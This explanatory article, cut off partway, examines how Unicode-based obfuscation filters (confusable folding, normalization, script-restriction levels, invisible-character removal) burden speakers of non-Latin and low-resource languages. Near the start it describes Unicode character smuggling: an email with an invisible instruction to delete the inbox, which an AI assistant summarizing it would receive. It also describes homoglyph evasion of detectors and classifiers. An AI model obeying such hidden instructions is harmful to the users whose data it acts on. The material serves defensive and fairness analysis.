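# What Obfuscation Filters Cost Users of Non-Latin Scripts and Low-Resource Languages

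## Scripts, look-alike characters and the two kinds of error

Obfuscation filters are programs that look for disguised text before it reaches a language model or a moderation system. To get a banned word past a service, someone may swap a few letters for near-identical ones from another alphabet, or put invisible characters between them. Services respond by reversing the swaps, or by deleting or rejecting the characters. But most of these characters also have legitimate uses. Russian needs Cyrillic letters that look Latin, Persian needs an invisible character inside ordinary words, and a Hindi speaker may write half a message in English. A filter that cannot distinguish such writing from disguised text makes mistakes, and these affect speakers of some languages far more often than others.

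### Code points, scripts and tokens

Computers store text as numbers. *The Unicode Standard* (Unicode Consortium, version 18.0, 2026) assigns each character a unique number called a code point, which programmers write in hexadecimal after "U+". The Latin letter a is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter а, which Russian uses for a similar sound, is U+0430. The two look identical in most fonts, but computers treat them as different characters.

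The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, explains that Unicode encodes characters and leaves their drawn shapes to fonts. It merges duplicates within an alphabet, so French, German and English share one Y, but it deliberately keeps look-alikes from different alphabets separate. Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek ο have three code points, partly because many older encodings already encoded them separately. A capital D with a bar through it also has three code points because each version has a different lowercase form.

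A script is a writing system such as Latin, Cyrillic or Devanagari. Several languages can share a script, and one language can use several. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025) notes that Russian, Ukrainian and Serbian each use a different subset of Cyrillic, that Japanese combines four scripts, including Latin, and that Turkish moved from Arabic script to Latin. It also gives every code point a script value, with a special value for characters that several scripts share. Software can use these values to check whether a word mixes scripts. Many ordinary words do, such as the Russian for "IT company", "IT-компания", which combines Latin and Cyrillic letters.

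Most language models do not work on letters directly. A tokenizer first cuts the text into chunks from a fixed vocabulary, called tokens, and the model receives their ID numbers. A common English word like "cat" is usually a single token. If the Cyrillic letter U+0430 replaces the "a", the vocabulary has no such word, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments, and the model gets a sequence that was rare in its training data. Something similar can happen to honest text in languages with little data, which tokenizers split into more and smaller pieces, as Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*.

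### How disguised text misleads

Text obfuscation means altering the characters of a text so that software and people read it differently. A keyword list is the easiest filter to evade because it compares code points, so a listed word containing one letter from another script no longer matches. A classifier, a model trained to sort texts into categories such as safe and unsafe, fails less predictably. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026), a study of classifiers and other detectors of AI-written English, describes how look-alike and invisible characters change the tokens a detector receives while the page looks the same to a reader.

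Obfuscation sometimes targets the human reader. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) starts from the observation that people often can't distinguish character sequences that machines easily tell apart, which is why a web address with a Cyrillic а in it can pass for a bank's. Invisible characters can also hide a whole message. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives the example of an ordinary-looking email that contains an invisible instruction to delete the inbox. An AI assistant that summarizes the email receives that instruction with the visible text.

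Unusual characters are weak evidence of intent, though. Nemecek and colleagues recount that in April 2025 an education company noticed narrow no-break spaces in long answers from two OpenAI models. People took the spaces for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. Anyone who pasted such an answer into a form submitted unusual Unicode without knowing it.

The usual defenses are these:

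- Folding look-alikes: replace each one with the letter it imitates, so that U+0430 becomes a Latin a, often with the help of Unicode's confusables table.
- Limiting scripts: reject or flag text that combines, say, Latin and Cyrillic, for instance by the restriction levels that Unicode defines for identifiers such as domain names.
- Removing invisible characters: delete whatever takes up no room on the screen.
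- Flagging unusual text: let a language model score how predictable the text is, and stop text with high perplexity, the measure of how surprising it is.
- Learned classifiers: train a separate guard model to recognize unsafe requests and answers.

Developers often combine several of them. The pipeline in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a system for detecting AI-generated text, folds look-alikes, converts typographic quotation marks to plain ones, strips accents and other combining marks, deletes every Unicode format character and collapses extra spaces. These steps harm English text very little, but they would corrupt Russian. In Unicode's decomposed form, the letter й is и plus a combining mark, so stripping the mark leaves a different letter.

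### False positives and recall

A filter can go wrong by flagging a legitimate text or by letting an attack through. The false positive rate is the number of legitimate texts flagged divided by all legitimate texts. Recall is the number of attacks flagged divided by all attacks. Suppose a filter screens 10,000 messages, with these invented results:

| Messages | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
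| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate, English | 19 | 9,381 | 9,400 |
| Legitimate, Persian | 80 | 420 | 500 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Because attacks are rare, more than half of the 189 flagged messages are harmless. The 1% also averages two very different rates, 0.2% for English writers and 16% for Persian writers. A single rate for all traffic mostly reflects the rate for the most common language.

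Many filters produce a score and flag everything above a threshold, so raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more of what the filter is meant to catch. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports an extreme case, again from AI-text detection. At its default threshold, the detector caught 98.5% of machine-written texts but also flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts. A strict threshold eliminated false positives but cut recall to 1.2%, and no setting in between worked well. The detector seemed to respond to formal style, which machine text and scientific abstracts share. Changing the threshold cannot fix a filter that measures the wrong property, such as one that treats Cyrillic letters as a sign of disguise.

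Researchers commonly fix the false positive rate first and then compare recall. Shill and Nandi set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of one half of their unaltered human texts, then measured everything on the other half. At that setting, one detector caught 74% of machine-written texts, and a simpler one, which only averages how predictable the words are, caught 21%. All of their texts were in English, so the false positive rate on Persian could differ from 1% and would have to be measured by applying the same threshold to Persian text.

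### Blocked, altered or answered badly

A legitimate user can come to harm in three ways, and the false positive rate captures only the first.

A filter may block harmless text. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that, in a test of an input scanner for AI agents that make payments, a rule for detecting Hebrew imperatives flagged two harmless policy texts. The rule made this error because it matched a grammatical form that ordinary instructions also use. The test had only 50 synthetic samples, so it gives little evidence of how often this happens. Blocking tends to be visible, since the user gets a refusal and can rephrase or complain.

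A filter may instead silently alter the text. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, to keep two letters from connecting. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a word means "a letter" with this character and "names of" without it. A cleaning function in the AI-assistant gateway of *enclawed* (2026) deletes characters U+200B to U+200D, including the non-joiner, from text that comes from untrusted sources. A Persian message that passes through it reaches the model without its non-joiners, and the sender has no way of knowing.

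Latin-script languages can lose characters as well. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compares two sanitizers, programs that clean text before a model receives it. The narrower one converts Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin letters only inside Latin words, so it should leave a Russian sentence alone. The broader one also removes combining accents after Latin letters. Yoruba marks tone with accents, and a vowel such as ọ́ has no single code point, so at least one of its marks is always a separate character that this sanitizer would delete. These deletions don't count as false positives because the sanitizer flags nothing, so an audit that counts only blocked messages would miss them.

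Operators have to choose between blocking text and altering it. AWS offers code that removes one range of invisible characters and, separately, a rule that blocks the text without sending a cleaned version onward. AWS advises testing the rule for false positives on real traffic. Removing the characters has a small known drawback even here, because the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales depend on them and may reach the model as plain black flags.

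The third harm is a worse answer, since changing a single character can change a model's output. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) gave the image model DALL-E 2 the prompt "A photo of an actress" and got pictures of women of varied backgrounds. When they replaced the letter o with a look-alike from Korean, Odia or Arabic script, the pictures shifted to cultural stereotypes in face, clothing and jewelry. The experiment used foreign characters in an English prompt, and the model is now old, but the result makes it plausible that a filter which changes characters in a user's own language will also change the answer.

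A model can also give a bad answer with no filter involved. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that, in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Running the same prompts with the filter on and off separates the two causes, because bad answers that remain with the filter off come from the model.

### Script and resource level

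Hausa uses Latin letters, so look-alike characters don't explain that failure. Discussions of fairness tend to treat "non-Latin" and "low-resource" as one category, which obscures most of the distinctions that matter for filters.

A language's resource level describes how much data exists for it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts languages into classes from 0 to 5 by counting their labelled datasets in two research catalogs and their Wikipedia pages, a proxy for unlabelled text. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 0 has 2,191, about 88% of the total, with roughly a billion speakers between them, so a large number of speakers does not guarantee data. Some languages will have gained data since 2020, but researchers still use the scale.

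| Language | Script | Resource class | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Cyrillic | 4 | Character filters |
| Mandarin Chinese | Han | 5 | Character filters |
| Yoruba | Latin | 2 | Weak training data, plus accent removal |
| isiZulu | Latin | 2 | Weak training data |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 2 | Both |
| Telugu | Telugu | 1 | Both |

The last column is a rough inference from how the filters work. For example, folding barely changes Chinese characters because they have almost no look-alikes, but a rule against mixed scripts can catch a Chinese sentence that contains an English brand name.

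Nemecek and colleagues provide some evidence that a language's script affects how much hidden signal its text can hold, largely independently of its resource class. They studied watermarks that hide a signal in finished text by swapping in look-alikes or inserting invisible characters. A character with k interchangeable forms, counting itself, can carry log₂ k bits. They averaged this across characters, weighted by frequency, and added the room for invisible characters. English had a capacity of 7.09 bits per character and Khmer 2.14. Across 40 language varieties in 24 scripts, script accounted for 96% of the variation. Arabic, Persian and Urdu belong to three different resource classes, but their capacities fall within 0.29 bits of each other. Among the 11 Latin-script languages, capacity had no detectable link to resource class (rank correlation 0.095, p = 0.78), though eleven languages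 are too few to rule one out.

Nemecek and colleagues measured watermark capacity, the supply of characters that folding and deletion act on, which depends on the script. They did not measure false positive rates, and text in a script with few look-alikes may still trigger a filter for other reasons. When they compared whole scripts, capacity rose with resource class (correlation 0.54), because many lower-resourced languages use scripts for which Unicode lists few look-alikes. A study that groups all non-English languages together will therefore struggle to separate the effects of script from those of resource class.

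Weak training data causes safety problems that don't involve characters. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and trace poor safety in low-resource languages to uneven coverage in the models' training text, too few judgments by native speakers about which answers are better, and safety training that transfers badly from English. A harmful request in plain isiZulu contains one script, no look-alikes and nothing invisible, so a character filter has nothing to detect. Code-switching, the use of two or more languages in one message, is normal in many African settings, according to the same review, but it can make a message look statistically odd even when every letter is Latin.

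Anyone judging a filter therefore needs to know whose text it wrongly flags or quietly edits, counted separately for each language and script. They also need to know how large the safety gaps between languages are, such as how much more often the model gives unsafe answers to the same prompts in Amharic than in English. A character filter with no false positives could leave those gaps unchanged.

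## Replacing look-alike characters with a standard form

The most direct defense against look-alike letters is to convert all text to a standard form before checking it. Unicode's official conversions, the normalization forms, are fairly safe, but they leave a Cyrillic а unchanged. Changing it to a Latin a requires a second conversion, usually based on Unicode's confusables table. The Unicode Consortium built that table for comparing short names, such as domain names. Filters that use it to rewrite whole messages can damage ordinary Russian, Greek and Hindi.

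### NFC and NFKC

Many letters have more than one encoding. An é can be a single code point, U+00E9, or a plain e followed by a combining accent, U+0301. The two look the same, but a program that compares code points treats them as different, so one "café" may fail to match another. Normalization Form C (NFC) joins a letter and its accent into one code point wherever Unicode has one, while NFD splits them.

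A filter can apply NFC to text in almost any language without harm. One exception is text with Chinese characters that Unicode encodes twice for compatibility with older East Asian standards. NFC replaces the duplicate with the ordinary character, which can change how a Japanese surname looks.

NFKC does everything NFC does and also replaces characters that Unicode treats as variants of more basic ones. Wide Latin letters from Japanese typesetting become normal ones, and the joined character "ﬁ" becomes f and i. Bold mathematical letters, which people use to decorate words and sometimes to disguise them, become ordinary letters. These replacements can also change the meaning of a text, as when 10² becomes 102.

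NFKC also alters everyday Thai. The vowel sign ำ, as in น้ำ ("water"), is one code point, and NFKC splits it into two. A keyword list or tokenizer built on the usual encoding may then fail to recognize a very common word. NFKC splits a similar sign in Lao, with the same effect.

NFKC does less damage to English. Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into English texts and then cleaned them, using NFKC as the last step. This restored 97% of the texts exactly. The other 3% differed only because NFKC also changed characters that belonged to the original texts.

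Neither form converts between scripts, so Cyrillic look-alikes survive both.

### The skeleton algorithm

The confusables table deals with shape. It gives each look-alike a prototype, one or more characters that stand for everything of that shape. The prototype of Cyrillic а is Latin a, and the prototype of œ is o followed by e. In *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium uses the table to compute what it calls a skeleton:

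1. Convert the string to NFD, so that letters and accents are separate.
2. Delete characters that normally have no visible form, such as the zero-width non-joiner.
3. Replace every remaining character that has a prototype with that prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. If a string contains Hebrew or Arabic, the software first puts its characters in the order they would appear on screen, which can differ from their order in memory.

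The Russian word сера, "sulphur", consists of the code points U+0441, U+0435, U+0440 and U+0430. It has no accents or invisible characters, so steps 1 and 2 change nothing. Step 3 replaces the four letters with Latin c, e, p and a, and step 4 changes nothing. The resulting skeleton, "cepa", is also the skeleton of the Latin string "cepa", so the two strings are confusable. Neither is suspicious, because both are real words. In Spanish, *cepa* means a vine stock or a strain of a virus. A matching skeleton shows that a reader could mistake one string for the other, but not which one the writer meant.

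This is useful wherever names have to be distinct. *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39* describes a compiler that computes the skeleton of each new name in a program and warns the programmer if a different name already has the same skeleton. The compiler does not change the source code.

The Unicode Consortium says the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". They garble even English words. The table maps m to rn, because the two look alike in many fonts, and capital I to lowercase l, so the skeleton of "Improve" is "lrnprove". Step 2 also deletes the Persian non-joiner, so words that differ only in that character get the same skeleton. None of this matters in a comparison, because both strings go through the same steps and nobody reads the result.

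The table is also deliberately overinclusive. If one character resembles a second, and the second resembles a third, the table treats the first and third as look-alikes even if nobody would confuse them. The Consortium accepts this because it keeps the comparison simple. It also cautions, in guidance written with short identifiers in mind, that a search for strings with look-alikes in another script will probably flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings.

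### What folding achieved on English text

Many filters use the table to replace look-alike characters anyway. Shill and Nandi measured how much this helps and part of the harm it does. They tested nine detectors of AI-written English. Seven score how predictable a text is to a language model, and the other two are trained classifiers. They drew 1,440 human-written and 720 machine-written texts from each of two collections, RAID and DetectRL. They then altered the texts with changes such as paraphrases, synonyms, extra spaces, invisible characters and look-alike letters.

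Earlier studies had usually altered only the machine-written texts and compared them with untouched human ones. A detector can do well on such a test simply by reacting to the alteration. Shill and Nandi therefore altered the human texts too. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If S is the detector's score, H and M are the original human and machine texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ are the same texts after attack a, the two tests are:

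- One-sided: AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))
- Two-sided: AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

On unaltered RAID texts, a detector called Lastde had an AUROC of 0.84. Look-alike letters appeared to raise it to 0.97 in the one-sided test, but it was 0.55 in the two-sided test, where the human texts went through the same attack. Across both collections, detection seemed to improve in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and attack in the one-sided test, significantly in 31 of them. None produced a significant gain in the two-sided test.

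The false positive rate matters more to writers. At a threshold that flagged about 1% of untouched human texts, Lastde flagged 71% of human texts with look-alike letters, and a version of another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged 70%. Six of the nine detectors flagged 1% or fewer, but most of them failed to detect AI text with look-alikes. The recall of Binoculars, the strongest of the six on clean text, fell from 74% to 16%, and both trained classifiers caught nothing. When Shill and Nandi gave Fast-DetectGPT a larger language model, it became more accurate on clean text, but the share of human texts with look-alikes that it flagged rose from 1% to 23%. Some detectors flagged nearly every human text that contained invisible characters.

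Cleaning can protect honest writers as well as catch disguised text, at least when the stray characters don't belong there. Shill and Nandi stripped invisible characters, replaced look-alikes with standard forms and applied NFKC, leaving the thresholds unchanged. For the look-alikes, they compared a table of 47 pairs, mostly Cyrillic and Greek letters that resemble Latin ones, with the 1,861 entries in the full Unicode list that map to a basic Latin letter or symbol.

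| Result | 47 pairs | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes reversed, RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Look-alikes reversed, DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered texts changed, RAID | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Unaltered texts changed, DetectRL | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Recall after cleaning, as a share of recall on clean text, RAID | 86–104% | 80–105% |
| Detectors with more false positives on clean human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

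The small table looks clearly better on RAID, but Shill and Nandi built it to match the substitutions in RAID's own attack. On DetectRL, which uses other look-alikes, it missed more than a third of them. An operator who doesn't know which characters attackers will choose faces a situation closer to DetectRL. Even on RAID, the table restored only 31% of the texts exactly, because it lacked an entry for the Cyrillic capital І.

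The full list does more damage because it merges many characters. For instance, a look-alike of capital I becomes a lowercase l. The list also covers typographic punctuation, which probably accounts for many of the changes to ordinary English. Shill and Nandi must have left out entries that replace basic letters such as m, since otherwise nearly every text would have changed. A developer who applied the published table literally would change far more than 15% of texts.

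The count of four detectors with higher false positive rates doesn't show how many more people would be falsely accused. One of the four, a RoBERTa classifier, also got worse when Shill and Nandi combined the small table with a step that collapses repeated spaces. The full-list version apparently collapsed spaces too, since it repaired the repeated-space attack, so the longer list may not have caused the increase in that case.

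Folding also has no effect on disguises that don't substitute characters. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut Binoculars' recall from 74% to 30%, and cleaning the text couldn't reverse this. Folding doesn't fix unreliable detectors either. One trained classifier, RADAR, flagged 61% of human texts once they were cut to 50 words, about the length of a chat message. Most detectors' performance also depended more on which model had written the text than on any of the attacks.

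### The cost for Russian and other scripts

Both collections are in English, so the harm folding does to other languages has to be inferred from the tables. This is easy for Russian. The 47 pairs include seven lowercase Russian letters that together make up about 41% of the letters in Russian text, according to commonly cited frequencies: о (11.0%), е (8.5%), а (8.0%), с (5.5%), р (4.7%), у (2.6%) and х (1.0%).

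A count on a real text gives nearly the same result. The Russian version of Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has 133 letters. The small table would replace 56 of them (42%), including two capitals, and change 18 of the 26 words. It would leave only люди ("people") and seven one-letter words unchanged.

Readers would not notice the change, because the Latin replacements look identical to the Cyrillic letters. But in рождаются ("are born"), four letters would now be Latin and five Cyrillic. A tokenizer would probably split such a word into fragments, as it does with a disguised English word. Almost every longer word would mix scripts in this way, so a later check for mixed scripts could block the message because of letters the filter had substituted.

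Folding can weaken moderation in Russian too. If a service folds incoming messages but not its list of banned Russian words, most words on the list will no longer match, so more of the abusive messages would get through. Folding would also damage harmless Russian text.

Standardization also replaces Greek α, ο and ν, which are among the language's most common letters, as well as κ and ρ, with Latin look-alikes. Ukrainian loses і in addition to the affected letters it shares with Russian, and Serbian loses ј. Scientific English is also affected because it uses Greek letters as symbols. For example, ρ, which often stands for density, becomes p.

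The full Unicode list of look-alike characters is broader. The Unicode Consortium's example of two confusable words, Latin "circle" and Cyrillic "сігсӀе", depends on matching Russian г with r. *ENS Name Normalization*, a forum discussion about names for accounts on the Ethereum blockchain, counts 75 characters that are confusable with "o", including several forms of the Arabic letter heh, which is common in Arabic and Persian. The post describes such a mapping as potentially useful but says "it will brick some names", meaning some existing names would stop working.

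### Long s and the order of steps

NFKC replaces a character based on what it stands for, while the confusables table goes by what it looks like. They usually agree, but NFKC turns the long s (ſ), which printers once used inside words, into s, and the table turns it into f. They also disagree on the bold mathematical I, which NFKC converts to an ordinary I and the table to a lowercase l. The developer paultendo lists both conflicts in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

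If a filter uses both NFKC and the look-alike table, whichever runs first determines what "ſ" becomes. NFKC turns "ſecret" into "secret", while the table turns it into "fecret", which NFKC can't then correct. Running NFKC first isn't always better, since someone could use "ſ" in place of an "f", and then only the table would recover the intended word. To catch both uses of "ſ", a filter has to check two versions of the text. For honest users, the risk is mostly in quotations from old books, where a filter that runs the table first would turn "ſuck" into an obscenity.

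In a follow-up, *confusable detection without nfkc*, paultendo called the original framing too narrow because hardly any real systems apply NFKC before the table. Most follow the standard and use NFD, which leaves the long s unchanged, so the table converts it to f. This works for comparing two names, because both go through the same steps, but it causes problems when the output replaces the original text.

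Accents cause a similar problem, even with the small table. Russian ё is usually a single code point that is not among the 47 pairs, so folding doesn't change it. But ё can also be stored as a Cyrillic е plus two dots, and folding makes that е Latin. The same Russian word can therefore come out differently depending on the software that produced it. Running NFC before folding removes this inconsistency, although folding will still change every plain е.

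### The 2026 revision of the table

Unicode does not allow a character's normalization properties to change after release, and the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) lists no significant changes to the normalization forms. The confusables table has no such guarantee. A character's prototype can change between versions, so anyone who stores skeletons has to recompute them after an update.

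Version 18.0, released in September 2026, included an unusually large revision. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* describes corrections and additions from a large backlog of public suggestions. It also reports the removal of many unused lines for characters that NFD always replaces before the table is used, so removing them changes no results.

A January 2026 report to the Unicode Consortium gives the details. Part of the backlog consisted of suggestions that a contributor, David Corbett, had sent in 2018 and 2019. The report lists these changes as already made in the working files:

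- The danda (।), the full stop of Hindi, pairs with the vertical bar, and the double danda with two bars. Similar marks in Myanmar and several other scripts get the same treatment. The request came from a Unicode project that uses the bar as a syntax character, where contributors sometimes typed a danda by mistake.
- Most vowel signs of Thaana, the script of the Maldives, pair with general-purpose accents or with combinations of other Thaana signs.
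- Khmer, Lao, Sinhala and Myanmar gain pairs in which one character looks like a sequence of others. The Lao vowel ແ, for example, pairs with two copies of ເ.
- Thai and Tibetan gain one pair each, between a sign below or above the letter and a general-purpose accent.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Data (Confusables and Identifiers)* (2026) contains the final files for version 18.0. An operator who depends on a particular pair should look it up in those files, because the January report and the beta notes are both working documents, and the Consortium warned that beta files could still change.

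These additions make sense for comparing names, because someone could register a Lao name with two ເ in place of ແ and a reader could not spot it. They would be harmful as replacement rules. Thaana marks a vowel, or the absence of one, on nearly every consonant, so a fold that used the new pairs would alter almost every word of Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives. In Hindi, it would alter the end of most sentences by turning the danda into a vertical bar or whatever the bar itself maps to. Restricting the fold to basic Latin targets, as Shill and Nandi did, would exclude the Thaana pairs but probably not the danda.

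The backlog also suggests that a script's low number of listed look-alikes can reflect how little attention the script has received. The Unicode Consortium notes that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need special attention. As these scripts receive it, filters that fold will start to affect languages they used to leave alone. The Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026) reports that ICU, a widely used library for handling text, moved to Unicode 18 in October. A service that takes its table from a library like this may alter more text after a routine upgrade, even if no one edits its filter.

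### Folding everything, some words or only a copy

The simplest design, used in the detection pipeline in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, converts every character in every message to its standard form and passes on the result. This suits a service that handles only English, though it can still corrupt formulas and names. In a service that handles other languages, it rewrites Russian, Ukrainian, Greek and Serbian text whenever it appears, and with the full list it also rewrites Arabic, Persian and Hindi.

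A narrower design replaces look-alikes only inside words that mix scripts, much like the more cautious sanitizer in *Antares-Smaug*. It damages legitimate mixed-script words. Russian speakers attach Cyrillic endings to foreign abbreviations, as in the colloquial SMSка ("text message"), and the filter would replace the final Cyrillic а with a Latin one. It would also damage "IT-компания" if it doesn't treat the hyphen as the end of a word.

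Typing errors also produce words that mix scripts. Latin c and Cyrillic с share a key on the standard Russian keyboard, so a writer who switches layouts a moment too late can easily put a Latin c in a Russian word. A filter that always folds toward Latin would keep that error and change several correct Cyrillic letters to Latin. Folding toward the script of most letters in the word would correct the error.

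This design also misses words written entirely in look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "scope", which can be spelled entirely in Cyrillic letters as "ѕсоре". Because that spelling uses only one script, a filter that converts only mixed-script words leaves it unchanged.

The third design folds a copy of the text, uses it only for checking and sends the original to the model. This is closest to what the Consortium intended, since the skeleton is again used for comparison. Russian, Thai and Persian users keep their text as they wrote it, and a fully Cyrillic "ѕсоре" still matches the Latin word. However, the text that the copy is compared with must also be folded. An entry such as "modern" in a keyword list has to become "rnodern", or it will never match a skeleton.

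Folding a copy of the message doesn't prevent false positives. Russian сор ("litter") has the skeleton "cop", and море ("sea") in capitals has the skeleton "MOPE". If a keyword list contains the Latin look-alike of a harmless Russian word, the filter will flag the Russian word every time. The folded copy is less suitable for a learned classifier than for keyword matching, because more than 40% of the letters in a Russian message would be wrong. The classifier should use the original message, and only keyword matching should use the folded copy.

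Folding only a copy of the text for the check also weakens security. If the check misses a disguised message, the model receives it unchanged and may still be able to interpret it. Folding the original would remove some of the disguise, but it would also rewrite everyone else's text.

Context can remove many of the remaining false positives. The Consortium suggests using it for domain names, where Cyrillic "сігсӀе" is reasonable under the Russian domain .рф but suspicious under .com. A message filter can check the neighboring words instead. "Сера" among other Russian words is almost certainly sulphur, but a single Cyrillic word that looks like a banned English one, in the middle of an English sentence, deserves a closer look.

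## Limiting which scripts may appear together

A script filter checks which writing systems occur together and flags unusual combinations, without rewriting the text. Spelling "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic letters mixes Latin and Cyrillic in one word, which ordinary English never does, so software can flag the word without a table of look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* defines this test and six restriction levels that set how much mixing to accept. The levels are meant for identifiers, such as domain names, account names and the names in program code. A message filter that uses them will flag a lot of ordinary writing, far more in some languages than in others.

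### How software detects mixed scripts

The test starts from the Script_Extensions property, which gives each character the set of scripts that commonly use it. The Latin letter "a" has the set {Latin}. The Arabic comma has a set of seven scripts, including Arabic, Syriac and Thaana. Spaces, the digits 0 to 9 and most symbols are "Common", so they can accompany any script.

The Unicode Consortium explains that the simpler Script property isn't enough because it allows only one value per character. The mark ー, which lengthens a vowel in Japanese, belongs to both Hiragana and Katakana, so its Script value has to be Common. A test that relied on this value would accept ー in the middle of an English word. Script_Extensions lists both Hiragana and Katakana for the mark, so the test can treat it as Japanese.

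Japanese needs a further adjustment because it normally combines the two syllabaries with Han characters, the ones it shares with Chinese. The standard therefore adds whole writing systems to the sets, and calls the result the augmented script set:

- Han characters gain Japanese, Korean, Han with Bopomofo (phonetic letters used in Taiwan), and traditional Han with Latin.
- Hiragana and Katakana gain Japanese.
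- Hangul, the Korean alphabet, gains Korean.
- Bopomofo gains Han with Bopomofo.
- Latin letters gain traditional Han with Latin.

Common characters get the set of all scripts. If A(c) is the augmented set of a character c, the resolved script set of a string s is whatever all its characters have in common:

R(s) = A(c₁) ∩ A(c₂) ∩ … ∩ A(cₙ)

A string s is mixed-script if R(s), the intersection of its characters' script sets, is empty, and single-script otherwise. For example, ねガ has one Hiragana character with the set {Hiragana, Japanese} and one Katakana character with the set {Katakana, Japanese}. Both sets include Japanese, so the string is single-script. "Сirсlе" has three Cyrillic letters with the set {Cyrillic} and three Latin letters with the set {Latin, traditional Han with Latin}. These sets have no scripts in common, so the string is mixed-script.

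Because Han and Latin have a combined value, the Chinese for "download PDF" counts as single-script whether it is written in traditional characters (下載PDF) or simplified ones (下载PDF). A home-made filter that just counts scripts would flag both. In Japanese, PDF保存 ("save PDF") is also single-script, but PDFを保存, which adds the ordinary grammatical particle を, is mixed because Hiragana has no combined value with Latin.

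Words written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes pass the test. So does "𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾" in mathematical letters, because Unicode assigns those letters to the Common script. Catching these words requires another method, such as comparing skeletons.

### The six restriction levels

Each level accepts everything the stricter levels accept:

1. **ASCII-Only.** Every character is one of the 128 in ASCII, the old American standard. This rules out the French "café" as well as all Russian.
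2. **Single Script.** The resolved script set is not empty.
3. **Highly Restrictive.** Latin may also accompany Japanese, Korean, or Han with Bopomofo.
4. **Moderately Restrictive.** Latin may also accompany any one other script that Unicode recommends for identifiers, except Cyrillic and Greek.
5. **Minimally Restrictive.** Any scripts may mix, as in the standard's examples "Ωmega" and "Toys-Я-Us".
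6. **Unrestricted.** Anything goes, including characters outside the identifier profile.

The profile is a list of permitted characters that an application can apply in addition to the script test. If it does, every character must be on the list at levels 1 to 5. Unicode's own version, the General Security Profile, gives each character a status, Allowed or Restricted, and one or more types that explain the status. Most Allowed characters have the type Recommended, which means they belong to a script in widespread everyday use. A few punctuation marks that occur inside words, such as the hyphen and the Catalan middle dot, have the type Inclusion.

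Restricted covers much more, including Limited_Use for living scripts with less everyday use and Exclusion, mostly for historic ones. Other types cover obsolete letters, technical symbols, invisible characters and characters that NFKC replaces. The vowel sign in the very common Thai word น้ำ ("water") is in this last group, so the profile rejects the word unless the software applies NFKC first.

Spaces and most punctuation are Restricted too, because they can't be part of an identifier, so a sentence is nearly always classified as Unrestricted. The Unicode Consortium says that excluding a character from identifiers doesn't affect its use in general text. Its rules for email addresses likewise require the part before the @ to meet a chosen restriction level, but allow the display name, such as "Joey", to contain mixed scripts and even emoji. The display name must still follow some structural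 rules, such as having no more than four accents or similar marks in a row.

### "Download PDF" in six languages

The table applies both tests to the phrase "download PDF", with "PDF" left in Latin letters. The Balinese version uses *unduh*, the Indonesian word for "download", written in Balinese letters.

| Language | Phrase | Other scripts | Strictest level, script test only | With the General Security Profile |
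|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | PDFをダウンロード | Hiragana, Katakana | Highly Restrictive | Highly Restrictive |
| Hindi | PDF डाउनलोड करें | Devanagari | Moderately Restrictive | Unrestricted |
| Russian | Скачать PDF | Cyrillic | Minimally Restrictive | Unrestricted |
| Greek | Λήψη PDF | Greek | Minimally Restrictive | Unrestricted |
| Amharic | PDF አውርድ | Ethiopic | Moderately Restrictive | Unrestricted |
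| Balinese | ᬉᬦ᭄ᬤᬸᬄ PDF | Balinese | Minimally Restrictive | Unrestricted |

To find the level of the Hindi phrase, the software first intersects all the sets. The Latin and Devanagari sets have no script in common, so the phrase is mixed. The software then discards every set that contains Latin, which leaves only {Devanagari}. None of the three East Asian writing systems covers that, so the phrase isn't Highly Restrictive. But Devanagari is a recommended script other than Cyrillic or Greek, so the phrase is Moderately Restrictive. The Russian and Balinese phrases both fail at this last step, the Russian because the standard excludes Cyrillic by name and the Balinese because its script isn't recommended.

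In the last column, five of the six phrases are Unrestricted because they contain a space. The English "Download PDF" would be Unrestricted for the same reason. Japanese keeps its level only because it doesn't put spaces between words. The standard lets developers allow the space as an exception, which returns Hindi, Russian, Greek and Amharic to the levels in the fourth column. Balinese stays Unrestricted because the profile also rejects its letters.

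### Why Cyrillic and Greek get stricter treatment

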